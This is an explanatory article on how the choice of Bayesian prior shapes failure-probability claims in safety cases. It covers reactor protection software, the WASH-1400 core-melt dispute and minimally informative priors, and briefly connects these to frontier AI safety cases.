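# Probability bounds, point estimates and the choice of prior in AI safety cases

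## What does a failure probability in a safety case claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power and defence. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for equipment projects at the UK Ministry of Defence, uses the definition in the ministry's own standard, under which the argument must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" in a given application and environment. The developer or operator uses test results, design analyses and expert judgements to support a top-level claim. A regulator or another decision-maker then accepts or rejects the argument. Researchers have applied the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,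 Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these safety cases in nearly the same terms, as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

The top-level claim in a safety case can be a yes-or-no statement. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The claim can also contain a number. For a system that acts only when called on, this is usually the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen use. The standard example is the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when sensor readings call for a shutdown. Each such call is a demand.

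Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount how one such number came about at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant that went through licensing in the early 1990s. The software in its primary protection system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 1 in 10,000. Experts in the industry could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger claim could be made. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative grounds, such as the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after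 the reactor had its licence.

A program can have a probability of failure even though it will fail every time the exact circumstances that made it fail recur. Some software engineers used to object that such a probability makes no sense, but Bishop and colleagues answer that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause failure or when they will occur. This uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance in the world, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) measures it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and here it concerns the value of the pfd. Running more tests on a finished program reduces the epistemic uncertainty but does not change the pfd.

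### 99% confidence from 4,602 demands

Bayesian statistics treats the unknown pfd as a quantity with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the test evidence, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The likelihood, which connects the two, is the probability of the observed evidence for each possible value of the pfd. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, used this approach to work out how long a reactor protection system must run without failure before an assessor can be 99% confident that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000. They considered the case where the assessor has no information about the system's development to build into the prior. With *p* for the pfd and *n* for the number of demands, the calculation goes as follows.

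1. Likelihood: if the demands are independent and share one failure probability *p*, the chance of seeing *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Prior: the uniform prior treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so its density is 1 throughout.
3. Posterior: Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The area under (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 1/(*n* + 1), so the posterior density is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.
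4. Confidence: the posterior probability that *p* lies below 0.001 is the area under that curve from 0 to 0.001, which is 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹.
5. Solution: for this to reach 0.99, 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ must be no larger than 0.01. Taking logarithms, *n* + 1 must be at least 4,602.87. The smallest whole number that works is 4,603, so *n* = 4,602.

Under the uniform prior, the assessor starts with an expected pfd of one half and only a 0.1% probability that the system meets its target. After the failure-free run, that probability rises to 99% and the expected pfd, the posterior mean, falls to 1 in 4,604. Littlewood and Wright calculate that if one demand had failed, the same 99% would require 6,635 demands in total.

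All of this assumes, as Bishop and colleagues note, that the testers can always tell a failure from a success and that each kind of demand comes up as often in the test as in real operation. Step 1 adds the independence assumption. Littlewood and Wright call it an idealisation but find it reasonable for a reactor, where demands are far apart in time and the system probably keeps no memory of the previous one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, are more doubtful, because the inputs that make a program fail can lie close together, so a run of similar inputs may produce failures in clusters.

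### Four different things called an interval

Safety engineers and statisticians use words like "interval", "range" and "bound" for at least four different results. All four usually take the assumptions about the test for granted, though an analyst can relax them. The results differ in what they add to those assumptions.

| Result | What it assumes besides the test model | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
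| Frequentist confidence bound | Nothing about the pfd except that it has one fixed value | How rarely would a system this bad, or worse, pass the test? |
| Bayesian credible interval | One prior | Given this prior and this test, where does the pfd probably lie? |
| Range from several priors | A handful of priors that the analyst chose to try | How far does the result move among these priors? |
| Bounds over every admissible prior | Constraints on the prior that the assessor can justify | What are the lowest and highest results that any prior within the constraints can give? |

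The confidence bound and the credible interval are easy to confuse because they almost coincide in the reactor example. The frequentist calculation has no prior and requires 0.999ⁿ to be no larger than 0.01. That takes 4,603 demands, one more than the Bayesian calculation, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one failure-free demand. But the 99% means something different in each case. The frequentist 99% describes the testing procedure, in which a system whose pfd is 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through 4,603 demands without failure at most 1% of the time. It doesn't give a probability for the pfd of the particular system being tested. Littlewood and Wright point out the awkward consequence that a bad system will eventually pass if its owner keeps sending it back for the same test, even without fixing its faults. The Bayesian 99% is a probability about this system's pfd, which is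 closer to what a regulator wants to know, but calculating it requires choosing a prior.

An analyst who doubts that choice can repeat the calculation with other priors, as a simple sensitivity analysis. With a more pessimistic prior, whose density rises in proportion to *p*, the same 4,602 clean demands give 94.4% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. With a more optimistic prior, equivalent to the uniform prior plus 999 earlier clean demands, they give 99.6%. A report might say that confidence ranges from 94.4% to 99.6%, and readers could easily mistake this range for a limit on how much the prior matters.

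It is not a limit, because other priors can give much lower confidence. Suppose the assessor suspects a particular fault that, if present, would make the pfd 1.2 in 1,000. The assessor assigns a 50% probability to the fault and spreads the other 50% uniformly over pfds from 0 to 1. The 4,602 clean demands then leave only about 5% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. A system with the fault has a 0.4% chance of producing such a clean run, but under the uniform half of the prior the chance is about 0.02%, because that half gives most of its weight to systems that fail often. The clean run is therefore evidence for the fault. Whether anyone should hold this prior is debatable, but trying three smooth priors would not have revealed this result.

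Bounds over every admissible prior, meaning every prior consistent with what the assessor can justify, are meant to close this gap. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is no greater than 1 in 1,000, partly because the developers had to meet a strict industry standard. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the analyst looks for the lowest and highest posterior results they produce. The difference between these two results is informative in robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how far results move when the prior or the model varies over a set. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that a small enough difference can make some ignorance about the prior acceptable. They distinguish this approach from conservative Bayesian inference, which reports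 only the worst result that the justified beliefs allow.

These bounds are informative only if the assessor can justify some constraints on the prior. Without any, the admissible priors include one that puts all its probability on a pfd of zero and another that puts it all on one half, and no number of failure-free demands can change either. Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 can then be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the bounds exclude nothing.

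### A claim, and confidence in the claim

A pfd is already a probability, so confidence in a claim about a pfd is a probability about a probability, and people tend to confuse the two. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. The forecast that tomorrow will be sunny is a claim about the world. If 19 out of 20 such forecasts have come true, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecast deserves 95% confidence, which reflects how reliable the forecasting is. A developer can increase confidence by making a weaker claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that is hard to support with confidence. The developer may be more confident in the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than some percentage.

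Now compare "we are 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000" with "the pfd is 1 in 1,000". Anyone who knows the pfd knows the chance of failure on the next demand. Anyone who has only the 99% statement does not. As Bishop and colleagues explain, the chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is the mean of the assessor's whole distribution for the pfd, and the 99% statement fixes a single point on that distribution. Put the 99% at a pfd of zero and the remaining 1% just above 1 in 1,000, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 100,000. Put the 99% right at 1 in 1,000 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails, and it is about 1 in 91. Both distributions fit the statement. (After a long clean run nobody could still believe in a system that always fails, but the statement on its own carries no record of the run.)

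Littlewood and Wright suspect that people treat a passed test as though the pfd really were 1 in 1,000, because 99% is nearly certain. They call this "very rash" in a critical application, because it ignores the remaining 1%'s contribution to the risk. They prefer to state the requirement as a prediction about future use. With the uniform prior, the 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the system will survive only the next 46 demands, and about 82% confidence that it will survive the next 1,000.

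Someone who took the pfd to be exactly 1 in 1,000 would have calculated a 37% chance of no failures in those 1,000 demands. This shortcut errs on the safe side here because the prior is uniform. If the prior put more probability on very bad systems, the shortcut would err the other way, and you can't tell from the 99% figure which case applies.

This difficulty came up in the Sizewell discussions. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reasoning at one stage was roughly that the experts were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat that more cautious figure as true in the calculations for the plant. It was not clear how confident the assessors were in the figure they finally accepted, how confident the regulator needed to be, or how to handle the remaining doubt.

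Doubt about the assumptions adds to the doubt from limited testing. The 99% in the reactor example holds only if the testers recognise every failure and the demands are representative and independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that these conditions all hold, and can say nothing about the pfd if they don't, is entitled to about 94% confidence in the claim (0.99 × 0.95). Bishop and colleagues note that doubt about assumptions is generally harder to quantify than doubt from a shortage of tests, and is likely to need expert judgement. When Barrett and colleagues write about confidence in AI safety cases, they mean confidence in the soundness of the whole argument, including parts that the number of tests doesn't measure.

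### What a clean record leaves to the prior

The suspected fault showed that the prior can overturn a result even when the target is modest and the test is long. For more demanding targets, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, because a clean run makes large pfds very implausible but hardly separates the small ones. After 4,602 clean demands, the likelihood is 0.63 for a pfd of 1 in 10,000, 0.955 for 1 in 100,000 and 0.995 for 1 in a million. If an assessor favours 1 in a million over 1 in 100,000 after the test, most of that preference must come from the prior.

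Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, therefore made prior assumptions an explicit input to their formulas, alongside the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, instead tried to use a prior that expresses total ignorance, so that the data alone would determine the result. They considered a program that runs continuously, where the unknown quantity is the failure rate per hour. The obvious candidate for such a prior works tolerably well with a reasonable amount of data, but if no failures have occurred, the posterior does not add up to a finite total and gives no predictions. A flat prior over failure rates does give a prediction, but a discouraging one. After any period without failure, the chance of surviving another period of the same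 length is only one half.

Littlewood and Strigini then gave the observer some genuine prior belief. The system was required to have a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning an even chance of running that long, and it had run for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure. They worked out what the observer must have believed before the test to conclude that the system met the requirement. They described prior belief with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities with two adjustable numbers, and looked at settings that give exactly even odds after the test. In one, the observer had to start with a 45.8% probability that the system would survive a million hours, and the test raised it by about four percentage points. In another, the observer had to start at 49.9%, and the test barely changed it.

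Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior belief if it has a scientific foundation, but they doubt that experience with similar products or faith in a development method usually provides one. When there are few or no failures, the test record cannot correct a prior that is badly wrong. Two assessors can then use the same record, make no arithmetic mistakes and still report very different probabilities of failure, as analysts did for the risk of reactor core melt.

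## How did the choice of prior change the estimated risk of reactor core melt?

By the mid-1970s, commercial water-cooled reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. A core melts when its fuel overheats, for example because the cooling fails, and this is the main way a reactor could release large amounts of radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), directed by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated how often this would happen. It measured the frequency in core melts per reactor-year. When this frequency is small, it nearly equals the probability that a given reactor's core melts in a given year.

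Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, so they estimated the risk from the failures of individual parts. They used event trees to map what could follow an initial fault, depending on whether each safety system worked. They used fault trees to trace a system's failure back to its pumps, valves and operators, for which some failure data existed. Combining the probabilities gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and the team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction.

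The *Reactor Safety Study* described nearly every uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The rate is then as likely to be more than five times the median as less than a fifth of it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) examined this practice in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They thought most of the lognormal fits to data were wrong by a factor of two or three at worst. They objected more strongly to using the lognormal where knowledge was missing.

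The reviewers' main example was the chance that three adjacent control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core, all fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred causes the other two rods to fail, the chance is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these figures as symmetric bounds on a logarithmic scale and took the midpoint, 10⁻⁹. On an ordinary scale their midpoint is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the reviewers round to 10⁻⁶. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". No data favoured either scale, and the choice changed the estimate by a factor of 500.

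Lewis and colleagues supported the tree methods and the use of expert judgement. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were much too narrow. When data were this sparse, they preferred to report bounds without a point estimate, but warned that the bounds must not be so wide as to be useless. The commission accepted the findings in January 1979, and its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

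Other analysts disagreed about the size and direction of the error. Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, thought the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12.

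### The study as one expert's opinion

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, treated the study's estimate as the opinion of an expert who might be wrong. They used Bayes' theorem to combine it with the operating record, by then 310 reactor-years without a core melt. Their paper appeared in *Nuclear Science and Engineering*, and the letters that followed laid out the calculation below, where λ is the frequency of core melts per reactor-year.

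1. Prior, from the operating record: they counted a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as 0.03 of a core melt. They expressed the record as a gamma distribution with shape 0.12 and rate 120, whose density is proportional to λ^(−0.88) × exp(−120λ). The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, here 0.001.
2. Likelihood, from expert opinion: the study's most likely value was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. After considering its critics, they judged this most probably ten times too low. They used a likelihood proportional to λ × exp(−6667λ), which peaks at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.
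3. Posterior: the product is proportional to λ^(0.12) × exp(−6787λ), a gamma distribution with shape 1.12 and rate 6787.

The posterior peaks at 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about one melt in 56,000 reactor-years, which is close to the value they had just judged to be ten times too low.

Apostolakis and Mosleh had put the reactor operating record in the prior and expert opinion in the likelihood. Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, objected that this was backwards, since analysts normally put opinion in the prior and observed data in the likelihood. He redid the calculation the usual way, but an arithmetic error in effect added 6,000 unobserved reactor-years without a core melt. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) caught the error in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, and Martz (1980) fixed it in *Corrigendum*.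 The correction moved his 95th percentile from 26% below theirs to 36% above it. The corrected posterior is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 6977.

On the principle, Apostolakis and Mosleh replied that Bayes' theorem can take in any new evidence, and that for events as rare as core melts the new evidence will nearly always be expert opinion. The mathematics supports them, because multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the same result in either order. If they had kept the record in the prior but written it as exp(−310λ), the likelihood of 310 reactor-years without a melt, they would have obtained Martz's corrected posterior exactly. The results differed because they had turned the record into a different curve, λ^(−0.88) × exp(−120λ). Martz's convention is still a useful safeguard, because the test model determines the likelihood of a count, which leaves less room to choose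 a curve by hand.

Martz also showed that the operating data barely changed the estimate. He fitted a gamma prior to the median and 95th percentile of the original study, then added the 310 reactor-years without a core melt. The median fell from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. Fitting the prior to the study's 5th and 95th percentiles instead gave a median of 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ before the data were added, so the choice of percentiles affected the median far more than the data did.

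### Minus 0.88 core melts

Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, found the source of the low peak by translating each curve into pseudo-data, meaning the record of melts and reactor-years that would produce a likelihood of the same shape. If melts occur at a constant rate λ, the likelihood of *k* melts in *T* reactor-years is proportional to λ^*k* × exp(−λ*T*). The exponent of λ therefore gives the number of melts, and the number multiplying −λ inside the exponential gives the reactor-years.

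- The expert opinion, λ × exp(−6667λ), acts like 1 melt in 6,667 reactor-years.
- The prior, λ^(−0.88) × exp(−120λ), acts like −0.88 melts in 120 reactor-years.
- Together they make 0.12 melts in 6,787 reactor-years, and 0.12/6787 is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The prior had nearly cancelled the single melt that represented the critics' doubts. By contrast, entering the record as 0.03 melts in 310 reactor-years gives a total of 1.03 melts in 6,977 reactor-years. The peak is then 1.48 × 10⁻⁴, almost the same as the 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ from expert opinion alone.

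According to Easterling, Apostolakis and Mosleh had wanted a prior with a mean of about 10⁻⁴, which is 0.03 divided by 310, and a 99th percentile of 1.5 × 10⁻². No distribution over positive frequencies can have both, because the 1% of probability at or above 1.5 × 10⁻² contributes at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the mean. They settled for a mean of 10⁻³ and believed that the higher mean made the prior conservative. But a gamma distribution with a 99th percentile fifteen times its mean must concentrate near zero, because otherwise its long upper tail would raise the mean. Half of this prior's probability lies below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and 5% lies below 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one melt in about 13 trillion reactor-years.

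The operating record can't justify such optimism, because 310 reactor-years without a core melt are almost equally likely at a melt rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and at 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Martz had at first called this prior so diffuse that leaving it out would give nearly the same results. That is roughly true of the upper percentiles but badly wrong for the peak. The prior spans many orders of magnitude but still strongly favours low rates, so leaving it out raises the peak from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

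The figure of −0.88 melts depends on which prior counts as having no data. Easterling's translation treats a flat density over λ as zero melts in zero years. Another candidate is a density proportional to 1/λ, which gives every tenfold range of frequencies the same weight. Measured against that baseline, the prior of Apostolakis and Mosleh is worth +0.12 melts in 120 reactor-years, which no longer looks impossible because the count is positive.

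The two analyses are no closer after the baseline changes. Martz treats the expert opinion as a prior, so his opinion curve must also be measured against the new baseline, where it becomes 2 melts in 6,667 reactor-years. Apostolakis and Mosleh treat the opinion as a likelihood, which stays at 1 melt. Their total is now 1.12 melts and his is 2, so the gap is still 0.88. They seem to have removed most of a melt under the flat baseline, but under the other baseline he seems to have added one. The minus sign is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. The weight that Apostolakis and Mosleh's prior gave to very small frequencies is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on any baseline. They conceded in *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980) that this weight was more than their knowledge could justify.

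### The mode moved eightfold and the upper tail hardly at all

The two analyses differ most in their modes, the peaks of their distributions. The table compares both analyses with the original study. All figures are core melts per reactor-year.

| Summary of the distribution | Original study | Posterior with the gamma prior (0.12, 120) | Posterior with 310 clean reactor-years as data | Ratio of the two posteriors |
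| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| Mode | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 |
| Median | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 |
| Mean | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| 95th percentile | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 |

The formulas for the mean and mode of a gamma distribution explain most of the pattern. The two posteriors have nearly the same rate, 6787 and 6977, but their shapes are 1.12 and 2. The mean is the shape divided by the rate, so it changes by less than a factor of two. The mode is the shape minus one, divided by the rate, so its numerator rises from 0.12 to 1 and the mode increases about eightfold.

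The upper tail hardly changes because the two posteriors differ mainly by a factor of λ^(0.88). This factor grows more than sevenfold between frequencies of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which greatly changes the relative probabilities at the low end, but it grows by only about 30% between 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.8 × 10⁻⁴. In that higher range, the exponential term makes the density fall quickly, at a rate set almost entirely by the 6,667 pseudo-years of expert opinion that both analyses share.

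The eightfold shift also depends partly on the scale of the axis. Risk analysts often plot frequencies on a logarithmic axis, and redrawing a density on that axis moves its peak. For a gamma distribution, the peak moves to the mean. The peaks of the two posteriors would therefore differ by a factor of only 1.7 on a logarithmic plot, although the distributions are unchanged.

The mean is again the number to use for predicting accidents. For 100 reactors, the means in the table imply about a 1.7% or a 2.9% chance of a melt somewhere in the next year, while the modes would imply 0.2% or 1.4%. The original study used its median to put the chance for 100 reactors at 1 in 200, but its mean gives roughly 1 in 110. Lewis and colleagues noted that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

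Apostolakis and Mosleh accepted that their mode was too low, but they did not think the other changes were very significant for a risk analysis. This mattered because Rasmussen had cited their work to Congress in February 1979 to support his own study. Easterling objected to that use of their work. Apostolakis and Mosleh replied that Rasmussen had quoted only the 95th percentile from their results and had warned that other analysts might have made different judgements.

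The choice of prior had little effect on the upper tail of the posterior, largely because both analyses used the same expert opinion. A different opinion would have changed the 95th percentile. If the analysts had taken the original study at face value, using a curve of the same shape that peaked at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the opinion would have been equivalent to 1 melt in 66,667 reactor-years, and both 95th percentiles would have been about ten times lower. Easterling let the tenfold correction stand as a personal assessment, though he thought it optimistic, and Martz warned that a different reading of the critics would change the results significantly.

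The choice of prior would have mattered less if both analyses had added one core melt to their data. With nothing else changed, the modes would have been 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which differ by a factor of less than two.

### One scram record, two counts

Apostolakis and Mosleh also denied that moving the data into the likelihood would make an analysis objective. In their 1979 reply, they cited the record of scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the record held one failure in 7,908 trials. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, offered several readings of the same record, including no failures in 114,332 tests.

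The review by Lewis and colleagues reports that operators testing a US-designed boiling water reactor in Germany found the shutdown system inoperable, and that the commission's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly testing, that is one failure in 7,908 tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes a 1963 failure at the Kahl plant in Germany, probably the same event, and criticises an article that suggested leaving scram failures out of the statistics. To produce such a count, the analysts first had to decide whether a fault found in a test is a failure, whether a foreign plant belongs in the record, and what counts as a trial.

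These decisions can matter as much as the prior. Under the uniform prior from the reactor protection example, an assessor who counts one failure in 7,908 trials can be about 19% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. With no failures in 114,332 trials, the confidence is 99.999%. The prior is the same in both calculations, so varying it would not have revealed the disagreement.

Even when analysts agree on the number of core melts, they need a model to estimate the risk from it. Martz's likelihood assumes that melts occur at one constant rate. Apostolakis and Mosleh doubted this because plants differ and licensing rules had changed over the years. They also wondered how their critics would derive an objective likelihood from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues pointed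 out that one of the two had an automatic pump trip, which made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, and that many reactors in 1975 lacked this feature.

In *Comments on "WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction"*, Parry (1981) pointed out that the error bounds on WASH-1400's core-melt frequency combine lack of knowledge about fixed quantities with real differences between plants. More operating experience can reduce only the lack of knowledge. Lellouche replied that, with fewer than 300 plants and no melts, the only reasonable assumption was that the plants were identical, though he conceded that this was probably false. The assumption may be adequate for estimating an average, but a regulator licensing one plant can't rely on it, because that plant could be unsafe even if the average risk is low.

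### Coherence as objectivity

In their 1980 reply, Apostolakis and Mosleh defended the method but abandoned the numerical estimate. They held that "coherence is objectivity". Probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability and so do not contradict one another. An analyst who writes down every judgement as a distribution can check for contradictions, and critics can say exactly where they disagree.

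Because the prior was explicit, Easterling could trace the low mode to a single exponent. He could hardly have done that with a verbal judgement that meltdowns were unlikely. Apostolakis and Mosleh also admitted to skipping their own coherence check of comparing each value of the posterior with what they had said earlier. A most likely value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ is hard to reconcile with a statement that 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ is probably ten times too low.

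But coherence gives no basis for choosing between the gamma posteriors with shapes 1.12 and 2, because both follow correctly from Bayes' theorem. Choosing between them requires a reason to believe or disbelieve in very small melt frequencies, and neither the theorem nor 310 reactor-years without a core melt provides one. Calling the result objective also hides its dependence on this choice from readers who see only the final number, such as members of Congress.

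Apostolakis and Mosleh thought they might have escaped the criticism if they had done a sensitivity study and presented several posteriors. Even a small study would have helped. With the prior's rate kept at 120, raising its shape from 0.12 to 0.5 and then to 1 moves the posterior mode from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ and then 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, while the 95th percentile rises only from about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴. Those results would have given readers reason to distrust the mode, but would not have tested the tenfold correction or the assumption of a constant melt rate, which are the same in all three cases.

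## Do default priors and sensitivity tests make the choice of prior harmless?

After the core-melt dispute, nuclear analysts looked for priors that nobody could accuse them of choosing to suit the answer. They needed them for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the tree-based method of Rasmussen's study. Cook and Unwin (1986), in *Controlling principles for prior probability assignments in nuclear risk assessment*, addressed the complaint that PRA relied on judgements that outsiders could not inspect, stated with more precision than anyone could justify. They proposed that experts supply only what a simple bounding analysis would need, such as a lowest and a highest value. A fixed rule would then give the most uncertain probability distribution consistent with this input.

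Cook and Unwin admitted that their rules were partly conventional, and defended them by analogy with accounting practice and judicial decisions. A convention is useful here because two analysts with the same input get the same prior, much as two accountants using the same depreciation rule get the same book value. But the prior may still be inaccurate, just as a machine may not wear out at the rate used in the accounts.

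The usual measure of uncertainty in such rules is entropy. For a density π it is −∫ π log π, which grows as the density flattens. If the expert gives only a range, the maximum-entropy prior is uniform over that range. But whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. Suppose an expert knows only that a pfd lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. A prior that is flat in the pfd itself puts 90% of its probability above 1 in 1,000, while a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the pfd puts 25% there.

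### Half a failure in one trial

The Jeffreys prior avoids this dependence on scale. *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes its construction.

1. Find a scale on which a given number of tests measures the unknown quantity about equally precisely everywhere. For a pfd *p*, this scale is arcsin √*p*.
2. Spread the probability uniformly over that scale.
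3. Convert back to *p*. The density is then proportional to *p*^(−1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(−1/2).

The Jeffreys prior for a probability is a beta distribution, the counterpart of the gamma for quantities between 0 and 1, with both parameters equal to 0.5. Updating a beta prior adds the number of failures to the first parameter and the number of successes to the second. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so the Jeffreys prior acts like half a failure in one trial. For a frequency λ, the Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to λ^(−1/2), halfway between the two baselines in the core-melt dispute, and acts like half an event in zero time.

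An analyst gets the same Jeffreys posterior whether the calculation uses the pfd or its logarithm. But the prior's mean pfd is one half, and Atwood found that this can spoil an analysis of sparse data. He was studying whether the reliability of a standby system that injects coolant into boiling water reactors had changed over seven years. The pooled data gave a 5.8% chance that the system would fail when called on. But when Atwood applied the Jeffreys prior to each of six failure modes in each year, the estimate for every year was worse than the seven-year average.

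The cause was the small number of demands per year. In 1993, for example, the injection valve faced two relevant demands and opened both times. With the Jeffreys prior, its estimated chance of failure for that year is still 0.5/3, or 17%, although it failed only once in 59 demands over the whole period.

Atwood's remedy was the constrained noninformative prior. The analyst specifies its mean, and the prior is as close to uniform as that mean allows on the transformed scale on which the Jeffreys prior is uniform. For a frequency with specified mean λ₀, the result is a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and rate 1/(2λ₀). For a pfd, a beta distribution approximates the prior well. If the valve's prior mean comes from the pooled data, its estimated chance of failure in 1993 falls to 2.3%. This counts the 1993 data twice, once in the pooled mean and again in the update. Atwood noted that the prior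 should also reflect uncertainty in a mean estimated from data, but he did not include that refinement.

### Fifty demands on one pump

Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, tested how such priors respond to data. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory, and their example was a motor-driven pump with an assumed mean pfd of 0.001 and 50 demands to start. They compared four priors, with the Jeffreys prior as a reference:

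- The constrained noninformative prior, here a beta distribution with parameters 0.498 and 498.
- A mixture of two beta distributions, with 99% of the weight on a pump in good condition and 1% on a degraded pump whose mean pfd is 0.01.
- A logistic-normal prior, which puts a bell curve on the log odds of failure, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].
- A "robust" logistic-Cauchy prior, which replaces the bell curve with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are much heavier.

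The first two and the Jeffreys prior have simple enough formulas to work out the posterior mean by hand.

| Prior | No failures in 50 | 10 failures in 50 | 25 failures in 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeffreys | 0.0098 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Constrained noninformative | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Mixture | 0.0009 | 0.058 | 0.13 |

A pump that fails to start half the time doesn't have a pfd of 0.05. The constrained prior gives this answer because it carries as much weight as about 498 demands, ten times as many as the test. It also has a light tail, with only 0.1% of its probability above a pfd of about 0.01. Data therefore shift the estimate slowly, although, as Kelly and colleagues remark, one would expect a prior with maximum uncertainty to give way easily. The other definition of entropy, −∫ π log π in the pfd itself, produces a different maximum-entropy prior with the same mean, and 25 failures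 would then give an estimate of about 0.025.

The heavier-tailed priors do better when the data contradict them. The data outweigh the logistic-Cauchy prior from the second failure and the logistic-normal prior after the third. However, the Cauchy tail is heavier than Kelly and colleagues suggest. They write that every prior except the Jeffreys has the same mean, but the Cauchy distribution they specify gives about 8% probability to a pump that fails more than half the time, so its mean must be at least 0.04.

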